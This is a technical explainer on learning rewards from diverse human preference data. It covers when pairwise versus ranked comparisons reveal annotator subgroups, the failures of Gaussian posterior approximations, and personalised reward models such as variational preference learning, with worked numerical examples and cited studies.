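The choice of questions affects how many choice or ranking probabilities a learner has to measure. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins studied mixtures of two multinomial logits, the choice rule that the Plackett-Luce model applies at each step. According to Zhao and Xia, the three proved that for two equally common components over $m$ items, the number of randomly selected probabilities needed grows at least as fast as $m^2$. Zhao and Xia show that a number proportional to $m$ can be enough if the questions are well chosen and the components have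 unequal shares. Unequal shares presumably help because the learner can use them to match components across groups of items.

### What linear features add

If rewards are linear in the level of detail, pairwise comparisons can reveal that a population is mixed when its groups differ in size. In the 70/30 example, the share of answers that favour the more detailed response levels off at 70% as the difference in detail grows, whereas under a single reward function it would approach 100%.

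This check also works when rewards are nonlinear. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing level 2 over level 0 equal the log-odds of level 2 over level 1 plus those of level 1 over level 0, whatever the rewards are. In the 70/30 population, the sum is $0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52$, but the log-odds of level 2 over level 0 are only 0.84. Diminishing interest in extra detail can't explain this gap, because it would also reduce the log-odds of level 2 over level 1.

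The check loses power quickly as the groups become more equal in size. Suppose half the comparisons are between options one unit apart and half are between options two units apart. Detecting the mixture with 80% probability, again with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 600 comparisons for a 70/30 split, 2,400 for 60/40 and more than 200,000 for 51/49. The check can't detect an exact 50/50 split, because the log-odds are all zero and so add up perfectly.

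A plateau below 100% also doesn't prove that the groups have opposed preferences. Opposite weights cancel in pairwise data, so replacing the 30% minority and an equal share of the majority with people who have no preference leaves the results unchanged at any distance. Random answers have the same effect. The populations in this table therefore produce identical anonymous comparisons, but they differ in rankings of three items or in repeated comparisons at one unit.

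| Population | Share favouring the fuller response at one unit | At two units | Rank from most to least detailed | Rank from least to most detailed | Same person agrees twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% have weight +3, 30% have −3 | 68% | 70% | 63% | 27% | 91% |
| 40% have weight +3, 60% have no preference | 68% | 70% | 46% | 10% | 66% |
| All have weight +3, but 60% of their answers are random | 68% | 70% | 46% | 10% | 57% |

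A power series shows what pairwise data leave out:

$$\sigma(wd) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{wd}{4} - \frac{(wd)^3}{48} + \dots$$

Apart from the constant, the series contains only odd powers of $w$. Averaging over annotators therefore reveals the mean of $w$ and the mean of $w^3$, but never the mean of $w^2$, which a learner needs to calculate how widely the weights are spread. For three responses spaced $d$ units apart, the probability of choosing the middle one is

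$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{wd} + e^{-wd}} = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{(wd)^2}{9} + \dots,$$

which does contain $w^2$. With sufficiently varied sets of three, favourites reveal the average of every power of $w$, and if the weights are bounded these averages determine the whole population distribution. So when rewards are linear, sets of three can identify mixtures that would require sets of four if every response had its own free score.

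Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for "the necessity of ternary preferences", meaning comparisons among three options instead of two. They object that both RLHF and DPO rely on binary comparisons from annotators whom developers treat as alike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly explains that when subpopulations have systematically different preferences, binary labels mix their signals in ways that a learner can't disentangle without additional structure. The linear model shows why a third option can help, but its guarantee depends on rewards being linear in features that the developer knows. For real text, a neural network learns the features from the same annotators' answers.

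### What each remedy costs

Longer rankings can reveal groups without any record of who the annotators are, but they take more effort. An annotator who ranks six responses has to read them all and put them in an order consistent with 15 pairwise judgements, or 45 for ten responses. Developers also have to collect new data, because RLHF usually uses pairwise comparisons, as Liu and colleagues describe. The generated responses that Li and colleagues add to short rankings take less effort to obtain but contain no new human judgements.

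Collecting annotator identifiers can take almost no extra work. A labelling platform that pays people already records which answers came from the same account, and a random code links those answers as well as a name would. The remaining drawback is mostly privacy, since a long record of someone's preferences can reveal a lot about them even without a name.

When each comparison is tagged with its annotator's identifier, ordinary comparisons can recover groups without any assumption about the form of their reward functions. The proof of the factorial condition needs several independent answers from one source, and separate comparisons by the same person provide them. The theorem used in that proof also gives the numbers in the middle column, provided that all annotators answer the same questions and each stays in one group throughout.

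| Groups | Comparisons per annotator, with identifiers | Responses per ranking, without identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 10 |

All of these guarantees are generic except the one for two groups with rankings of four items. Two comparisons per person are enough to detect a lasting split but not, in general, to recover the groups behind it. In most real datasets annotators see different pairs, so the learner also needs a reward model to connect their answers, and errors in that model can distort the inferred groups.

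Myers and colleagues object that clustering data by annotator is inefficient. This is a good objection to fitting a separate reward function to each person, who may have answered only a few questions. It doesn't apply to a mixture in which all of an annotator's answers share a component, because everyone in a group then contributes to the same reward function. They also object that the same driver may be timid one day and aggressive the next, which is harder to answer. A developer can let the component vary within a person, but then the person's other answers are weaker evidence of which component produced a particular answer.

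Collecting more answers per person means reaching fewer people for the same money. A budget of 10,000 comparisons could cover one answer from each of 10,000 people or ten from each of 1,000. Asking 10,000 people represents the population better but cannot reveal an even split if every answer is a pairwise comparison. Ten answers per person can reveal one, but a group that makes up 2% of the population would have only about 20 members in the sample.

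Saravanan and colleagues suggest a compromise: collecting mostly anonymous comparisons, plus a smaller calibration set with repeated questions. They use the results to decide whether to average out the disagreement on a question, personalise the answer, or ask for more information. For a single question, their formula guarantees the right decision with 95% probability given about 36,000 anonymous answers, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers to a form with a "neither" option. This assumes that $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each at least 0.13 away from the thresholds for these decisions.

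Typical cases need far fewer answers than those numbers suggest. In the simulations, 512 anonymous answers per question and at most 64 of every other kind were enough to choose reliably. But the simulated annotators answered independently each time, whereas real people may remember their earlier answers.

Some developers don't need to recover the groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers a developer who wants one policy that maximises the average reward across user types. Using even minimal information about annotators can produce a better policy than treating them as identical, and full feedback from every type is enough to learn the best one.

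## When does a Gaussian approximation to the reward posterior fail?

A posterior over reward functions can help developers choose the next comparison, or keep a language model away from responses whose reward is very uncertain, but it rarely has a convenient formula. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) explain that a Gaussian prior combined with numerical ratings gives a Gaussian posterior if the rating errors are also Gaussian, but that combining the prior with comparisons does not. For comparisons, they suggest either drawing samples from the posterior or replacing it with a Gaussian using the Laplace approximation.

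The Laplace approximation starts at the posterior's peak $\hat{w}$ and expands the log-posterior around it to second order:

$$\log p(w \mid D) \approx \log p(\hat{w} \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat{w})^{\top} H\, (w - \hat{w}), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid D)\Big|_{w = \hat{w}}.$$

The first-order term is zero because the slope at a peak is zero. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the log-posterior curves downwards. Exponentiating both sides gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, so a sharper peak means a narrower Gaussian.

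With a flat prior and $n$ comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of detail, $H = n\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that favour the more detailed response. In the 70/30 example $p$ is 0.681, so 400 comparisons give $H \approx 87$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{87} \approx 0.11$ around the pooled weight of 0.76. The Gaussian approximation therefore puts about 95% of its probability between 0.55 and 0.97, although every annotator's weight is $+3$ or $-3$.

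### Where developers use it

A reward model with millions of parameters has a Hessian with trillions of entries, so researchers usually apply the Gaussian approximation to the last layer only. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes the exact Hessian for about 512 parameters in the final layer of a small language model. Training changed about 6 million parameters in total, including some in other layers, so the Gaussian covers only a small fraction of them.

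The method uses this Gaussian to choose which responses to compare. It draws a reward function from the posterior and picks the response that function scores highest. It then picks a second response, either another strong one or the one whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain. A parameter sets the balance between these two criteria. The baseline compares two randomly sampled responses.

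After 1,400 comparisons, the best setting predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly, against 56.1% for the baseline, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. Every setting beat the baseline in both experiments, so choosing the questions probably helped. The evidence that the uncertainty estimates were responsible is weaker, because the best setting in the larger experiment gave no weight to uncertainty when choosing the rival. The labels came from PairRM, an existing reward model used in place of a human annotator, so the data contained no disagreement between annotators.

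*RewardUQ* (2026) compares a Bayesian linear head with three alternatives: an ensemble of small neural networks, an ensemble of adapters, and a model that randomly switches off some of its features. The linear head multiplies a frozen language model's features by a vector of weights. It places a Gaussian prior on the weights and uses a Laplace approximation to their posterior. The study trained each method on three preference datasets, the largest with about 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on a separate benchmark. Its main score is higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones.

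The linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Starting from a language model already trained to predict preferences made a large difference to the methods with frozen features. Each pair in these data has one chosen and one rejected response. *RewardUQ* assumes a single reward function behind all the labels and treats other variation as random noise, so its results do not show how the methods behave when annotators want different things.

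*RewardUQ*'s tests could also miss the problem. A model is calibrated if responses to which it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. In the 70/30 example, the pooled reward is perfectly calibrated when the responses are one unit apart and overconfident only when they are further apart. *RewardUQ* found slight overconfidence in smaller models, but ordinary overfitting produces the same pattern.

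### Why disagreement does not create a second peak

If the model has one reward function that is linear in its features, and the prior is Gaussian, the posterior cannot have a separate peak for each group of annotators, even when the groups have opposed preferences.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison $i$. With a prior of mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, the log-posterior is

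$$\log p(w \mid D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(w^{\top}\Delta_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The second derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is negative everywhere. Hence, at any $w$ and not only at the peak,

$$H(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma'(w^{\top}\Delta_i)\, \Delta_i \Delta_i^{\top} + \lambda I, \qquad v^{\top} H(w)\, v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma'(w^{\top}\Delta_i)\,(v^{\top}\Delta_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 > 0$$

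for every nonzero direction $v$. The log-posterior therefore curves downwards along every straight line. Two peaks would need a dip somewhere on the line between them, and a function that always curves downwards has no dips.

In the proof, the annotators' answers affect only the sign of $\Delta_i$, and $\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$ is the same for either sign. Suppose one annotator picks the fuller response and another picks the shorter one. The first answer's log-likelihood is $\log\sigma(w)$, which increases with $w$, and the second's is $\log\sigma(-w)$, which decreases with $w$. Their sum has a single peak at $w = 0$.

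The result holds for the Bradley-Terry model, for Plackett-Luce rankings and, if the settings of the process are fixed, for the Gaussian-process models that Theiner and colleagues use. It does not hold for a neural network whose layers are all uncertain, because the reward is then not linear in the unknowns. It does hold if only the last layer is uncertain.

The width of the Gaussian is no better as an indicator of disagreement. This table shows results for 400 one-unit comparisons with a flat prior. The last column omits the factor $\sigma'$ from the Hessian, as *RewardUQ* does to avoid recomputing the whole sum whenever the weights change.

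| Annotators | Fitted weight | Standard deviation | Standard deviation without the factor σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have weight +3 | 3.0 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 70% have weight +3, 30% have −3 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Equal groups with weights +3 and −3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No preference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The posterior is widest when all the annotators agree, because nearly unanimous answers make the direction of a preference clear but barely distinguish a weight of 2.7 from one of 3.3. In the simplified version, the uncertainty depends only on which pairs the annotators saw, not on their choices.

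In the 70/30 case, the Gaussian approximates the posterior very well. The error comes from assuming that all annotators share one reward function, so computing the posterior more exactly would not fix it. More data would make the error worse in one respect, because the posterior would narrow around the same weight. After 40,000 comparisons, its standard deviation is 0.011 and it is still centered near 0.76. Even with the posterior from 400 comparisons, the method of Cercola and colleagues would almost never draw a negative weight, so it would nearly always propose the most detailed response as the best.

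The approximation's width can also understate how much the estimate would vary if the study were repeated. If 40 people drawn at random from the 70/30 population each made ten of the 400 comparisons, the fitted weight would vary from one group to another with a standard deviation of about 0.31. The Laplace approximation still gives 0.11, because the model treats each person's ten answers as independent evidence about everyone.

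### Where several peaks do arise

The proof requires that the reward is linear in the unknown weights, that the prior has one peak, and that we know which reward function produced each answer. A mixture doesn't meet the last requirement. It sums each answer's probability over the reward functions that could have produced it, and the logarithm of such a sum can have dips.

Extra peaks most often arise because a mixture's components are numbered arbitrarily and the prior usually treats them alike. For the 70/30 population, one peak has weights $(+3, -3)$ with a 70% share for component 1, and an equivalent peak has weights $(-3, +3)$ with a 30% share. A mixture of $M$ distinct components has $M!$ equivalent peaks, or 120 for five components. A consistency parameter that can be negative creates a similar pair of peaks, since reversing its sign and the sign of every reward leaves the predictions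 unchanged.

These peaks do little harm to a learner that stays on one of them, because each describes the same population. But the posterior mean averages over them, and for the 70/30 population it describes people who don't care about detail. Developers can avoid this by numbering the components in order of their weight on detail, although this works poorly if two components have similar weights on detail. They also need to count the peaks when comparing fits with different numbers of components by total posterior mass, because a Laplace estimate from a single peak leaves out a factor of $M!$, or 4.8 units of log-probability for five components.

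Other peaks represent genuinely different explanations. In the earlier example, a two-component mixture could divide the four annotators by their taste for detail or their taste for humour. The division by detail fitted about 1,100 times better because the annotators were more consistent about detail. If they had been equally consistent about both, the two divisions would have fitted equally well, but a Gaussian centred on either peak would have put nearly all its probability on that peak's division.

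Sparse data can also produce a posterior with several peaks for a single annotator if the prior favours simple explanations. Suppose a learner believes that an annotator cares about either detail or humour but not both, and in every comparison so far the annotator has picked a response that was both more detailed and funnier. The posterior then has two peaks, one for each feature. Asking the annotator to choose between a detailed, dull response and a short, funny one would distinguish between the two explanations. With a Gaussian prior on both weights, the posterior would instead have a single peak, with some weight on each feature.

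### A new annotator from a divided population

A prior with several peaks also arises when a learner meets someone new. Suppose earlier work has shown that 70% of people have weights near $+3$ and 30% have weights near $-3$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Before the new annotator answers anything, the learner's beliefs should be the population distribution itself:

$$p(w) = 0.7\,\mathcal{N}(w;\, 3,\, 0.5^2) + 0.3\,\mathcal{N}(w;\, -3,\, 0.5^2).$$

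One way to replace this with a Gaussian is to match its mean and variance. The mean is $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 3 = 1.2$. The variance is $0.25$ within the groups plus $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 6^2 = 7.56$ between them, so the standard deviation is 2.8. This Gaussian puts 14% of its probability within half a unit of 1.2, compared with the correct figure of 0.3%. The Laplace approximation is instead centred on the larger peak, with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, so it leaves out the minority.

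Now the annotator picks the shorter of two responses one unit apart. Averaged over each group's spread, this answer has probability 5.3% in the majority and 94.7% in the minority. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the annotator belongs to the majority:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.053}{0.7 \times 0.053 + 0.3 \times 0.947} \approx 0.11.$$

The Gaussian on the larger peak leaves out the smaller peak, so the answer cannot shift probability there. Its new peak is at $w = 2.76$, the solution of $4(3 - w) = \sigma(w)$, where the left side is the pull of the prior and the right side is the pull of the answer.

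| Beliefs | Before the answer | After the answer | Forecast that the next choice is the fuller response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 70% near +3, 30% near −3 | 11% near +3, 89% near −3 | 15% |
| Gaussian with matched mean and variance | Centre 1.2 | Centre −1.0 | 35% |
| Gaussian on the larger peak | Centre 3.0 | Centre 2.8 | 93% |

After the annotator chooses the shorter response a second time, the correct probability that they belong to the majority group falls to 0.9%. The mean of the Gaussian on the larger peak is still 2.5, and it would take 24 such answers in a row to bring it to zero. The matched Gaussian does much better because it is wide enough for its mean to change sign after one answer. It eventually reaches the right region, but until then a system using it would treat the annotator as though they mildly preferred brevity.

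These two Gaussians correspond to two standard ways of fitting an approximation. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (Baruah, 2025) distinguishes a criterion that heavily penalises missing any region where the posterior is high from one that heavily penalises covering regions where it is low. Among Gaussians, the first selects exactly the matched one, and the second selects one very close to the Gaussian on the larger peak. A developer who uses a library's default fitting method may have chosen one of these criteria without noticing.

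### Choosing the next question

The errors also affect methods that choose the question with the highest information gain. For the new annotator, comparing two responses one unit apart yields 0.62 bits under the correct beliefs, mostly because it reveals the person's group. The gain is 0.43 bits under the matched Gaussian and only about 0.01 bits under the Gaussian on the larger peak, where changing the distance between the responses hardly increases it. A learner using the Gaussian on the larger peak would treat the annotator's preferences as already known and use its questions elsewhere.

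Long (2021), in *Multimodal Information Gain in Bayesian Design of Experiments*, studies a related error, which occurs when the prior is correct but the method approximates the posterior by a single peak. Suppose the posterior will have $K$ separate peaks with the same width and probability. Describing where the true value lies requires saying which peak it is under, which takes $\log K$ units of information, and then where it is within that peak. The entropy of the posterior is therefore

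$$\text{entropy of one peak} + \log K.$$

A method that captures only one of the posterior's $K$ peaks underestimates the remaining uncertainty by $\log K$ and therefore overestimates the information gain by the same amount. The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, but its formula for several peaks gives the sign used here. In its worked example with three peaks, the single-peak estimate of information gain is also higher than the estimate for all three.

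If every available question leaves the same number of peaks, the error adds the same constant to each question's score and does not affect the choice. The extra peaks from numbering a mixture's components are therefore harmless here. The error does affect the choice when questions differ in how many peaks they would eliminate. If one question would leave two equal peaks and another would leave one of the same width, the second provides one more bit of information, but the single-peak method scores them equally.

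### Alternatives and their costs

For a new annotator, the learner can fix this by keeping one Gaussian for each component, together with the probability that the annotator belongs to it, and updating both after every answer. With two components, this only about doubles the storage. The learner doesn't need to search for the peaks, because the fitted mixture already gives their locations.

When the peaks are unknown, finding them is the main expense. Long starts an optimiser from many random points, fits a Gaussian at each peak it finds, and weights each Gaussian by the height and width of its peak. Height alone can mislead: in Baruah's example from particle physics, two peaks are equally high, but for a fixed value of the other coordinate one is about six times as wide and so holds most of the probability. If a random start reaches each of $K$ peaks with probability at least $p$, the number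 of searches

$$n \geq \frac{\log(\beta / K)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

is enough to keep the probability of missing any peak below $\beta$. For eight equally accessible peaks and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 33 searches. For two peaks, one of which attracts only 1% of starts, it is about 300. The developer usually knows neither $K$ nor $p$, so the formula gives a sense of the cost but no guarantee in practice. Searching for all 120 numberings of five components would take about 850 runs and return the same mixture each time, which is a good reason to fix the numbering first.

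The method can still be much faster than direct simulation. Long tested it on locating sensors from the distances between them, where several arrangements can fit the measurements. It took 74 seconds to estimate the information gain, while direct simulation needed about 26 days for comparable accuracy. But the method approximates each peak with a Gaussian, which causes errors when there are few measurements. Long corrects these errors by drawing samples from the fitted mixture and reweighting them according to the true posterior.

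Markov chain sampling, which Myers and colleagues used for their 17 unknowns, doesn't assume any shape for the peaks, but a chain can get stuck at one peak. In the new-annotator example, the density halfway between the groups is about one 50-millionth of its highest value. Running many chains, as Myers and colleagues did, finds both peaks if the starting points are scattered, but the share of chains that end at each peak reflects where they started. If the starting points are spread evenly between $-6$ and $+6$, half the chains end near $-3$, when only 30% should.

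An ensemble consists of separate reward models, but in the usual version they all learn from the same pooled answers. In the 70/30 example, each model would learn a weight near 0.76, and training each one on a random resample of 400 comparisons would give a spread of about 0.11, the same as the Laplace approximation. The models differ because the data are limited, so their spread doesn't show whether the annotators disagree. *RewardUQ* also reduces each ensemble to a mean and a standard deviation, so two clusters of models would look the same as one broad cluster.

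Ensembles can also show spurious uncertainty because the arbitrary constant in a reward function can differ between members. *RewardUQ* counters this with a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. Another penalty can keep each member near its random starting point to preserve variety, so the apparent uncertainty depends partly on how the developer tunes that penalty. The study trained 20 small networks or eight adapters per ensemble, and limited compute restricted the adapter ensembles to language models of up to 4 billion parameters.

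A normalising flow is a neural network that reshapes samples from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, into samples from a complicated one. Because the transformation is smooth and reversible, it has to stretch the Gaussian very thinly to empty the space between two peaks. Baruah found that these flows leave false "bridges" of probability between the peaks. In the running example, a bridge would wrongly suggest that some annotators have weights near zero.

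Starting from several Gaussians instead of one can remove the bridges, if the developer uses the right number. Baruah compared three starting distributions for a target with three peaks, using two measures of error: the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives little weight to small amounts of misplaced probability, and the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the probability is from where it belongs.

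| Gaussians in the starting distribution | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.079 |

Two Gaussians were worse than one on the second measure, possibly because one of them had to cover two peaks. The training loss was almost identical in all three cases, so it would not have revealed the problem. Baruah tested no more than three peaks and did not try more Gaussians than peaks.

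Baruah's training method also needs prior samples that fall where the posterior is high. For the 400-comparison posterior and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, about 11% of samples would be effective. With ten independent features measured equally well, about one in three billion would be. Other ways of training flows don't need such samples, but they would still have difficulty separating peaks, because that difficulty comes from the flow itself.

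### When the Gaussian is adequate

For one annotator with a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the concavity proof guarantees that the posterior has a single peak, but a few unanimous answers can make it quite lopsided. Suppose the prior on the weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the annotator picks the fuller response in all five one-unit comparisons. The Laplace approximation gives a 4% chance that this annotator prefers brevity, while the exact posterior gives only about 0.5%. The Gaussian is too cautious here, which is often tolerable, and the asymmetry fades as mixed answers accumulate.

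The general argument for a Gaussian approximation with large samples is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, use it to justify a Laplace approximation for linear reward weights inferred from an expert's behaviour. The theorem requires that the data eventually determine the weights, but Vuorio and colleagues note that entire classes of reward functions can explain the same demonstrations equally well. The posterior keeps the prior's shape and width in any direction that the demonstrations do not constrain, however many demonstrations there are, so a Gaussian there is only as good as the developer's choice of prior.

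A Gaussian over the parameters of the right model can describe even a divided population. Suppose 100 annotators from the 70/30 population, with weights of exactly $+3$ and $-3$, each make ten one-unit comparisons. The learner records who gave each answer and fits a mixture with two components. Once the numbering of the components is fixed, the posterior is close to a single Gaussian, with the majority's weight at about $3.0 \pm 0.2$, the minority's at $-3.0 \pm 0.3$, and the majority's share at $70\% \pm 5$ percentage points. The predicted distribution of the next annotator's weight still has two peaks, and the learner can calculate it from these three parameters.

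## How can a reward model adapt to each annotator?

When a population consists of two groups with known weights of $+3$ and $-3$, one or two answers are usually enough to identify a new annotator's group. Language-model rewards are harder to adapt, because the developer rarely knows in advance which differences between people matter, and annotators judge long texts that differ in many ways. Several methods therefore train one network to summarise what a person has chosen or asked for, and another to compute rewards that depend on the summary.

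### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each person by a latent user variable $z$, a vector that a network infers from the person's answers. Variational preference learning (VPL) requires comparisons to be grouped by annotator, but the annotators can be anonymous. Several answers from the same annotator can reveal two groups even when the groups are equally large, so VPL uses the right kind of data for the running example.

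For each annotator $h$, with a set of comparisons $D_h$, training works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, and a small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector per answer.
2. A self-attention layer, which can combine a varying number of items, merges the answer vectors. Its output gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian $q(z \mid D_h)$. These two steps make up the encoder.
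3. The learner draws a value of $z$ from this Gaussian.
4. A reward network, also called the decoder, takes $z$ together with the vector for a prompt and response and returns a reward $r(x, y, z)$.
5. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two such rewards into a predicted choice, and the learner adjusts both networks to improve the prediction.

The training objective, averaged over annotators, is

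$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}, z) - r(x, y^{-}, z)\big)\Big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h) \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

where the first term is also averaged over the annotator's comparisons. That term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises distance between the annotator's Gaussian and a prior $p(z)$, which is itself Gaussian, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact likelihood of a person's answers would require averaging over every possible $z$, which is too expensive. If the first term were a sum over the person's answers instead of an average and $\kappa$ were 1, the objective would be a lower bound on the logarithm of that likelihood.

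Poddar and colleagues also give $z$ to the policy. During training they draw $z$ from the prior and reward the policy with $r(x, y, z)$, so that one policy learns many behaviours. For a new user, the encoder infers $z$ from a few answers, and the policy uses it with no further training.

### How one Gaussian can cover several reward functions

VPL summarises each person with a single Gaussian, but this does not bring back the problem of the previous section, because the Gaussian describes $z$ rather than the reward weights. Suppose $z$ is a single number with a standard Gaussian prior, and the decoder gives detail a weight of $+3$ when $z$ is above $-0.52$ and $-3$ otherwise. A standard Gaussian has 70% of its probability above $-0.52$, so the decoder turns one peak in $z$ into two peaks in the weight, matching the 70/30 population.

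A Gaussian over $z$ can also represent uncertainty about one person. If a new annotator from this population picks the shorter of two responses one unit apart, the probability that they belong to the majority falls from 70% to 10%. A Gaussian with mean $-1.16$ and standard deviation 0.51 represents this belief correctly, because 10% of its probability is above the threshold. A linear decoder, $w = a + bz$, could not represent this belief, because it would turn a Gaussian over $z$ into a Gaussian over weights.

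A neural network usually replaces the sudden jump with a steep slope. If the weight is $3\tanh\big(10(z + 0.52)\big)$, the model gives about 8% of the population a weight between $-2.5$ and $+2.5$, although nobody has a weight in that range. Normalising flows leave the same false bridges between peaks. The arrangement of the groups also matters. If people who want brevity, people with no preference and people who want detail lie in that order along one line, a learner that is undecided between the two outer groups must put a lot of probability on the middle group. With more dimensions, the encoder can place the three groups so that none lies between the other two.

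### Putting rewards on a common scale

Rewards for different values of $z$ can have very different scales, partly because nearly unanimous answers barely constrain the strength of a preference. This makes it hard to train one policy on all of these rewards.

Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw reward of a response with its average probability of beating a sample of other responses:

$$\tilde{r}(x, y, z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x, y, z) - r(x, y', z)\big)\Big].$$

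The score always lies between 0 and 1. If each response counts as beating itself half the time, an annotator with weight $+3$ on detail gives responses with detail levels 0, 1 and 2 scores of 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82. Doubling the weight doubles the raw reward gap between the least and most detailed responses from 6 to 12, but changes the scores only to 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83.

This score is a Borda count computed separately for each user. It stops users with large raw rewards from dominating training, but it also makes a strong preference look almost the same as an extremely strong one. Losing that distinction matters less for a policy that serves each user separately than it did for a pooled reward. In a simulated maze, policies trained on these scores reached the user's goal more often than policies trained on raw rewards or on rewards rescaled in two simpler ways.

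### The 2024 experiments

The control experiments used simulated users who wanted a robot to go to different places or put objects in different locations. Standard reward learning, which fits a single reward to all users, averaged their goals or followed the majority, while VPL usually reached the individual user's goal. When 100 users ranked five places for a bowl, VPL also did considerably better than the single reward.

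For their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues simulated users from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores responses on several criteria. In UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds users who care about instruction-following and others who care about truthfulness. The simpler Pets dataset contains descriptions of animals, and its two types of user disagree only about cats and dogs. The table shows the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

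| Dataset | Language model | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-2 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The single reward's result on UF-P-2 was almost inevitable because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed. Whichever response a single reward favours, it is right for one type and wrong for the other. VPL's 75%, however, shows that the encoder extracted useful information from a few answers. In a separate test with only the honesty type from UF-P-4, a single reward predicted 77.0% of choices and VPL 77.2%. This suggests that having to identify the user reduced VPL's accuracy only slightly in UF-P-2 but considerably in UF-P-4, although the other criteria may be harder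 to predict than honesty.

These results provide less evidence about the Gaussian prior. According to the paper's appendix, $\kappa$ was zero in the UltraFeedback experiments, so nothing kept the inferred values of $z$ close to the prior. An encoder trained this way can still identify users, but a policy trained on values of $z$ drawn from the prior might be trained on values that no real user has. Poddar and colleagues did not train language-model policies, so this problem did not arise in their tests.

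### When the model ignores the latent user variable

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL often stops using $z$. The encoder gives every annotator the same Gaussian and the reward network works without $z$, so VPL learns a single reward function for everyone. Researchers call this posterior collapse and have long known it in variational autoencoders, on which VPL is based.

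Collapse can be optimal under the objective itself. In the 70/30 example with one-unit comparisons, knowing the annotator's group improves the average log-likelihood by 0.44 per answer. A latent variable that reveals the group incurs a penalty of at least 0.61, the entropy of a 70/30 split. With $\kappa = 1$ and the averaged objective above, the learner therefore does best by treating all annotators alike. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the penalty is small enough for the group to be worth encoding.

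However, this trade-off can't explain what Kim and Kim observed. They set $\kappa$ between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, which makes the penalty for revealing a group negligible. On UF-P-2, VPL even collapsed at the smallest value but used $z$ at the middle one. Their explanation is that noisy answers and long texts make $z$ unreliable early in training, so the reward network learns to predict from the prompt and response alone. Separating people then doesn't improve the likelihood, and even a weak penalty eventually pulls the encoder's output back to the prior.

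To measure collapse, Kim and Kim count "active units", the entries of $z$ whose inferred mean varies noticeably between annotators. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of $\kappa$, with either of two Llama 3 models. It predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as a single reward. Even when $z$ does vary between annotators, the variation may not improve predictions. For the smaller model on UF-P-2, 88% of units were active at the middle value of $\kappa$, but VPL's accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for a single reward.

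These figures don't directly contradict the 2024 results. A single reward could not reach 62% if the two types disagreed on every pair, so Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2 must include many pairs on which the types agree. Their training set is also much larger, at 55,636 examples compared with roughly 8,000 labelled pairs in the original. When people mostly agree, $z$ improves few predictions, and a network can more easily learn to ignore it.

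### Learning from a mirrored annotator

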